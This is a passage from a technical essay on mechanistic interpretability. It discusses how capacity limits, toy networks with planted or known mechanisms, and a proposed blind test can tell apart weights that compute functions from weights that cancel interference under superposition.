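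An auditor can use this to check a cleaned description of a network. Suppose the auditor claims that the network sends a million features to a million places in an arbitrary order, and that a description with 100,000 16-bit weights captures all of this. Specifying the order alone takes about 18.5 million bits, but those weights hold only 1.6 million. Unless the positions of the weights contain the missing information, either the description leaves something out or the order is less arbitrary than the auditor claims.

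Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to their limit, using about √m log m neurons to compute *m* pairwise ANDs. The design works best when few features are active, because allowing *v* active features multiplies the network's size by about v2ᵛ log m. The v2ᵛ factor is 24 for three features and about 21 million for twenty. Training may also do little to push a network toward the limit. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a network trained to compute ANDs that remained far from the limit because the experimenters restricted the number of neurons but gave the network plenty of parameters.

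### Functions that take no training to compute

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a less compact construction, in which layers of width *d* imitate logical circuits of width about d^1.5. Some of its layers only correct errors, which keeps a deep network accurate. A realistic audit has to count these layers as part of the capacity used for cancellation.

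The basic step in the construction computes the AND of every pair of *m* features with about m^(2/3) neurons. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. The AND of a pair is read by averaging the neurons that receive both features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, 100 neurons are enough for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features.

This only appears to break Adler and Shavit's limit, which is below 10,000 for 100 neurons. Computing every pair is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to record any choice of pairs. The readouts contain the information about which neurons to average. Hänni and colleagues even proved that a sufficiently wide network with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable.

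An auditor who trains a probe (a linear readout fitted to activations) may find thousands of logical functions in a layer that never learned any of them. Counting them all would make the model appear to exceed its capacity. Only functions that later layers use belong in the count. A randomly initialised network is a useful control for the probe.

### Errors on average and errors in the worst case

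The number of dimensions a layer needs also depends on how success is defined. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a layer that stores *m* on-off features along random directions, with *k* of them active. For each pair of features, a separate unit adds their matched-filter readouts and applies a threshold. Apart from interference, the sum is 2 if both features are active, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is, so a natural threshold is 1.5.

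Li and colleagues compared two standards. One requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, while the other requires the probability that every output is correct to approach one. The table gives the dimensions needed under their formulas for a million features, ten of them active.

| Threshold | Expected errors approach zero | All outputs almost certainly correct |
|---|---|---|
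| 1.5 | 2,580 | 2,190 |
| Best value | 1,520 | 1,370 |

Keeping the average number of errors low is, surprisingly, harder than getting most cases entirely right. Many units share each feature, so one bad readout can make thousands of outputs wrong at once. If one case in a thousand produces 10,000 errors and the rest are perfect, the expected number of errors per case is 10. The gap between the two standards approaches a factor of two when activity is extremely sparse, and disappears if no two units share a feature. An auditor who wants to rule out rare cases with many errors should look at how errors cluster as well as at their average number.

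Raising the threshold from 1.5 to about 1.63 reduces the number of dimensions needed to get every output right by roughly 820. The extra 0.13 serves only to block interference. It helps because about ten million pairs have one active feature and only 45 have two, so there are far more chances for a false positive than for a false negative.

Each unit in this layer reads only along its own two directions, so no weight cancels any particular feature. The layer can still read 500 billion pairs with 1,370 dimensions, though each pair needs its own output unit. A very high load is therefore not evidence of cancelling weights. The number of dimensions also doesn't show which method a layer uses, because a layer with 2,600 dimensions could meet either standard with either threshold. If log *k* grows as fast as log *m*, all four requirements become equal to first order.

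### Counting functions in the one-layer transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and 331 million virtual weights. Its sample suggested that 47.6% of the virtual weights are helpful, which would be about 158 million. But the virtual weights depend on only about 4.5 million numbers, since the transcoder adds about 2.1 million and replaces the MLP's half a million. The helpful weights therefore can't all be independent functions.

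If training had chosen the positions of these weights freely, the positions alone would contain too much information to store. The table shows how many bits it takes to specify an arbitrary set of each size from the 331 million weights.

| Selection | Number of weights | Bits needed to specify it |
|---|---|---|
| All helpful weights | 158 million | 330 million |
| Enough for 99% of the total helpfulness | 45 million | 190 million |
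| Enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 8 million | 55 million |

At 32 bits each, the transformer's parameters hold about 93 million bits, so the two larger selections can't be arbitrary. The positions in the smallest selection could be, but its 8 million weights outnumber the parameters, so the weights' sizes can't all vary independently.

One explanation, which Turner and colleagues suspect is right, is that tokens and transcoder features are a poor basis for describing the model. They suggest that the model may group tokens by language or part of speech. Suppose it has learned that any of 500 nouns can precede any of 200 verbs. Written in terms of tokens, this rule takes 100,000 weights, all of which may be helpful. With one feature for nouns and one for verbs, the same rule takes 701 weights, with 500 into the noun feature, 200 out of the verb feature and one between them.

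The choice of dictionary also affects the count. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on a larger model in which the number of transcoder features in use grew with dictionary size at both sizes tested. A larger dictionary would give the one-layer transformer more virtual weights, and probably more that are helpful, without adding to what the model can do.

Shared structure could also make many weights helpful without any simple rule behind them. The direct connections between 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens pass through 256 dimensions, so about 2 million free numbers determine 16.8 million weights, and roughly seven out of eight weights follow from the others. When training adjusts a direction to improve one prediction, it changes thousands of others, and some of those will improve by accident. The sample fits this idea, since about 55% of the weights that had any effect were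 helpful and 45% were harmful, which is close to an even split. (The other 12.7% of weights had no effect.) Measurement error doesn't fully explain the helpful weights, because tens of percent of all weights were clearly helpful, but their benefit could still be accidental.

Many helpful weights may only offset other weights. For example, the direct weight from "IN" to "utions" is misleading, and other paths counteract it. Some of the weights in those paths may help only because the direct weight is wrong. If so, a count of helpful weights includes corrections that a larger network wouldn't need.

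These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes, but they predict different results. If the basis is the problem, describing the model with better features should greatly reduce the number of helpful weights. If offsetting is common, removing groups of opposing weights together should raise the loss by much less than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Accidental benefits should mostly change when the model is retrained from a different random start, but many cancelling weights should change too.

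Capacity limits can't show whether a particular weight is functional or cancels interference, because they apply only to totals. A network that uses a weight to cancel an overlap can have the same number of features, dimensions and parameters as one that uses it for inhibition the task requires, so every bound in this section is the same for both. An auditor could swap the labels of a functional weight and a cancelling weight without changing which capacity checks the audit passes.

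## Trying the method on networks whose answer is known

Anyone can check an auditor's labels on a network whose weights have known roles, because an experimenter either planted the roles or worked out the mechanism. Comparing the labels with the known roles shows how often the auditor confused a functional weight with a cancelling one, which capacity limits can't show.

A useful test network needs functional weights, interference between its features, and weights that cancel some of that interference. It also needs a way to switch the cancellation off, because a method could find the cancelling weights for a poor reason, for instance because they happen to be the smallest. With the cancellation off, a sound method should report no cancelling weights.

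Few networks meet all these conditions. LISTA networks contain a known cancelling matrix, but they only recover features and don't compute anything from them. Vaintrob's denoising network corrects interference without separate cancelling weights.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The most thoroughly explained trained candidate is a network from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim with 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and 100 outputs. Each output should equal the ReLU of the corresponding input. Each input is active 2% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. With 100 neurons, each input could have its own neuron, so the ideal connection between an input and any other input's output is zero.

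When trained with squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions perfectly and did not compute the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, it computed all of them about equally well, as did networks trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8. The best comparison network that shared no neurons between functions had 26 times the loss.

In a post on toy models of superposition, Linda and Phil explain why squared error does not favor sharing dimensions among features. With the three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane, one feature active at strength 1, and a linear readout scaled by *c*, the active feature's readout is *c* and the other two are −*c*/2. The network could instead store two features perfectly and drop the third.

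| Loss | Drop one feature | Share the plane | Lowest loss when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1/3 | (1 − *c*)² + *c*²/2 | 1/3 |
| Fourth power | 1/3 | (1 − *c*)⁴ + *c*⁴/8 | 1/27 |

Both minima are at *c* = 2/3. The two arrangements do equally well on squared error, but sharing does much better on fourth-power error, which gives one large error more weight than several small ones. Linda and Phil worked out the squared-error case and acknowledge that their general proof has gaps. The result also depends on the readout being linear. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues applies a ReLU after the readout, and squared error was enough to produce superposition in that model.

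The trained network's input weights fall into two groups. Each input has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword. Its weights to the other neurons average −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. To check that the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied the activations produced by one feature onto the codeword neurons of another. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was then the strongest.

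The output weights are almost a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. The pseudoinverse is the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none, and apart from the scale of each row, it is the linear readout with the least interference. Borobia and colleagues also found readouts close to that minimum in networks that learned the same task under the fourth-power loss. They have released the weights of all 400 of their networks, which could be used for more tests.

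Once the codewords are known, three numbers describe most of the network: one value for weights inside a codeword, one for weights outside it, and a scale for the decoder. A network built from this description has 1.13 times the trained network's loss. Codewords designed by hand did about as well, at 1.12 times the loss, when each had five neurons, every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, and the codewords overlapped little.

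The remaining difference is harder to explain. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation among the large weights. Yet the best-fitting weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The trained network can therefore test whether a method separates the two groups of weights, but not whether it correctly explains the variation within each group, since that explanation isn't known. The full answer is known for the hand-designed version, but its weights didn't come from training.

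Interference also affects the functional connections. When a single input is active and positive, its output reaches only about 81% of the correct value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain that shrinking all outputs reduces the leak into the many inactive outputs. The MMSE readout in the earlier example shrank its signal to 0.740 for a similar reason. No single weight makes this correction, so the answer key has to record it for the whole network.

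### Do the small negative weights cancel anything?

About 4,450 of the 5,000 input weights are close to −0.02. They would serve no purpose in an uncompressed network, so they are either leftover interference or weights that cancel it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not report a run with these weights set to zero, but the published averages allow a rough calculation.

Two codewords share 0.56 neurons on average. If all weights outside the codewords were zero, the input weights of two features would have an average cosine similarity of 0.10. Weights of −0.02 there reduce the average to 0.02. The hand-built network of rotating circuits used small negative values in the same way, to make interference average out. The correction doesn't target particular pairs, so two features that share no neurons have a similarity of about −0.09 when it would otherwise be zero.

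The ReLU complicates this. Suppose features A and B each have a codeword of five neurons, with one neuron in common, and a simplified readout of A averages A's five neurons and divides the result by 0.34.

| Value of A | Value of B | Correct output for A | With the small weights | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
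| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The small weights reduce the error by about a quarter when both features are active. They have no effect when only B is active and positive, because the ReLU blocks the negative values they produce. When only B is active and negative, they cause a small error, since a negative weight turns a negative input into a positive value.

So these weights behave partly like cancelling weights and partly like a new source of interference. Inputs like the one in the last row are about 25 times as common as inputs with both features active, but errors are raised to the fourth power, so an error of 0.05 adds very little. The simplified readout isn't enough to determine whether the small weights help overall, because that also depends on pairs that share no neurons and on the real decoder. The real decoder resembles the input weights and probably subtracts part of the leak.

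A direct test would be to refit the description with the weights outside the codewords fixed at zero. If these small weights cancel interference, the loss should rise above 1.13 times the trained loss, and the rise should come from inputs with several active features. If the loss stays the same or falls, they are leftovers.

The experimenter has to refit the decoder after removing the small weights. Replacing the trained decoder with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15%, but a network trained with that restriction from the start had only 5% more loss than the original. Most of the increase came from a mismatch between the two layers. Removing the small weights without refitting could create a similar mismatch and make them look more useful than they are.

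Ranking the input weights by size would put the whole group last. Each one is about a seventeenth the size of a codeword weight, and deleting them all would remove only about 3% of the total squared weight. But for a single feature they add up to −0.89, compared with +1.87 for the codeword. The forty small paths that together offset one large path present the same difficulty.

### A low loss from the wrong mechanism

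The task of computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons comes from Braun and colleagues, who trained their network with squared error. A network that computes half of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an expected squared error of 1/6 for each ignored function when its input is active, or 1/12 (0.0833) averaged over all 100 functions. Their network had a lower loss, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions.

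Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the leak through the residual connection described earlier. They showed that training with this leak is equivalent to training a plain network on the labels

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M contains the overlaps between the network's random input directions, with their signs reversed. The labels for one function therefore include small amounts of the other inputs.

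They then varied the size of M's entries. With M set to zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs was no lower than 0.0833. The loss fell as the entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose again as they grew larger. A network trained with M lost its advantage immediately when they continued its training on clean labels, which rules out the possibility that the noise had merely helped training find a good solution.

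The original network had also looked convincing because it responded to all 100 inputs about equally and each function drew on a combination of neurons, as in the later network trained under the fourth-power loss. But neither the low loss nor the even responses revealed the mechanism. An auditor faces the same problem when a cleaned description reproduces a model's outputs, because a different mechanism could produce them too.

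The flawed network could still be useful for testing cancellation, because setting M to zero removes the leak that its neurons can offset. An experimenter could train versions with and without M and check whether a method finds cancelling weights only where there is a leak. The known answer would be incomplete, however, because the weights that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone beat the simple baseline but didn't match the trained network's loss.

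### Weights with more than one role

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained a network to make the AND of every pair of 100 on-off inputs readable, with three inputs active at a time and usually 1,000 neurons. Each neuron ended up with only two distinct input weights, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. So for any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to the signs of their two weights. The table gives each class's output when the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are active.

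| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer classes, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The negative weights are essential because they make the classes respond differently, and they also balance the interference. A third active input adds 0.1 to most neurons and subtracts 0.25 from the others, so its average contribution is only 0.0125, and the readout averages over many neurons.

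Each input in this network belongs to 99 of the 4,950 pairs and disturbs the other 4,851, so the same weight is functional for some outputs and a source of interference for the rest. The correct labels must therefore be given for each combination of weight and output, rather than for each weight. Newgas found the same arrangement even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own, so a shortage of neurons isn't the only cause. Newgas suggests the circuit as a testbed for interpretability tools. It would be especially good for revealing the errors of methods that allow each weight only one role.

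Gibson's *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026) describes a network that combines two roles in one neuron. The network receives a mixture of a few tokens in varying amounts and has to give each of them the same probability and all other tokens none. Training assigned each token a code, a small set of neurons. The neurons appear to cap the sum of the codes, so that a position counts once however many tokens use it. A token's score depends on how much of its code is covered. A Bloom filter, a compact way to store a set, works on the same principle.

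Suppose token A has code {1, 2, 3} and strength 1.4, token B has code {3, 4, 5} and strength 1, and the cap is 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the codes | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Amount subtracted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the subtraction, A scores 5.2 and B scores 4.4. Afterwards, both score 3. At position 3, the neuron subtracts 0.4 because the task requires it to ignore differences in strength. It subtracts another 1.0 to cancel the interference caused by overlapping codes. If B is absent, the neuron subtracts only the 0.4, so an experimenter can separate the two roles by changing the input but not by deleting the neuron.

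In the trained network, the tokens with positive weights into a neuron are exactly those with negative weights out of it, as this mechanism requires. Gibson could not fully explain why the final probabilities are so close to equal. The network's occasional errors differ from ordinary interference. A token with code {2, 3, 4} would score 3 in this example and receive the same probability as A and B, although it isn't in the input. Such false positives are rare but large, so a test that measures only average loss could miss them.

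### A planted formula

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) came close to a blind test. They paired 16 on-off inputs at random and trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to detect whether both members of any pair were active. The network's weights showed overlapping codes and apparent cancellation.

In one network, inputs 3 and 11 formed a pair and shared six neurons that raised the output. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different pairs but shared two of those neurons, so together they sent a false signal. Another neuron offset this signal by responding strongly to inputs 3 and 4 and lowering the output. It hardly responded to inputs 3 and 11 together because its weights from them had opposite signs.

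Eight neurons, one per pair, could have performed the task without such corrections. Adler and colleagues think training settles on overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. The training data also mattered. In experiments they mention where 90% of the examples were positive, very few neurons lowered the output. An auditor therefore can't predict the number of cancelling weights from the number of features and neurons alone.

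The method looks for the hidden pairs using only the absolute values of the weights into the first layer. It matches each input with the one whose absolute weights correlate most strongly with its own. The experiment covered ten random formulas at each of several network sizes and amounts of training data. When there was enough data for the network to learn the task well, the method almost always recovered the whole formula.

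This is good evidence that weights alone can reveal a simple function. But the method works partly because it ignores signs, and the signs distinguish neurons that support an answer from those that offset false signals. So a method can recover all the functional relations without identifying any cancelling weights.

### A blind test

These cases suggest the following test, which no published study appears to have run in full.

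1. Plant the roles. Build a network with known functional connections, overlapping features and a separate cancelling path of adjustable strength. Add some inhibition that the task requires, with weights of similar size, so that size and sign don't give the answer away.
2. Hide the labels. Shuffle the features and neurons, and apply a random rotation wherever this leaves the network's output unchanged.
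3. Run the method with settings chosen on other networks.
4. Repeat the test with the cancelling path switched off, and again with enough neurons to avoid interference altogether. Any cancelling weights the method reports in these networks are false alarms.
5. Count the errors in each class, including weights with several roles. Then remove all the weights that the method calls unnecessary and measure the loss, both on ordinary inputs and on inputs with many active features.

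Reporting errors separately for each class prevents good results on a large class from hiding failure on a small one. If the small negative weights in the fourth-power network turn out to be cancelling weights, a method that labeled every input weight as cancelling would be right about 89% of them but wrong about every codeword weight. Measuring the loss provides a different check, since mistakes on weak weights may each do little damage but add up to a lot.

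Several methods have passed parts of such a test. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that its method recovers known mechanisms in toy models better than APD and avoids shrinking the components. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) introduces L3D, which looks for groups of weights that explain how the loss changes from one input to another. L3D recovered planted subnetworks almost perfectly.

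| Method | Known answer | What the test graded |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for individual weights | Effect of each ablation in a small network | Real weights against interference |
| Pattern formula | Images with planted suppressors | Signal pixels against all others |
| APD and SPD | Toy models with known mechanisms | Recovered components |
| L3D | Toy models with planted subnetworks | Recovered subnetworks |
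| Correlating input weights | Random formulas | Recovered pairs of inputs |

None of these tests treated cancelling weights as a separate class. The test of the pattern formula comes closest, because suppressor variables play a similar role, but the experimenters planted them in the data, not the network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network to test parameter decomposition and other methods.

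### From toy networks to language models

A method that passes these tests could still fail on a language model, where an auditor has to estimate the features. In all the trained examples above, the experimenter knows them exactly. An earlier example showed that even a small error in an estimated direction can make a cancelling weight look harmful, so a fairer test would give the method slightly wrong directions and measure how quickly its labels get worse as the error grows.

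The networks also have only one hidden layer, so they can't test for interference that reaches an active circuit only in the second layer of computation, or for the way later layers in a language model can compensate for an ablation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether their mechanism persists in deeper networks or whether error-correcting layers appear. They also trained a network ten times as large, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. Its errors were again spread evenly across features, but they did not check whether it used the same codewords. The hand-built network of rotating circuits would be a harder test because it has several layers and the purpose of every weight is known.

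Independent inputs make the labels unusually clear. When features occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, an overlap can carry useful information, and the same weight may both use that information and offset interference. An experimenter could build correlations into the inputs, but would then have to decide how much of each overlap is useful before grading any method. Independent inputs can also make methods that rely on patterns of shared activity, such as ERA and TWERA, look worse than they are.
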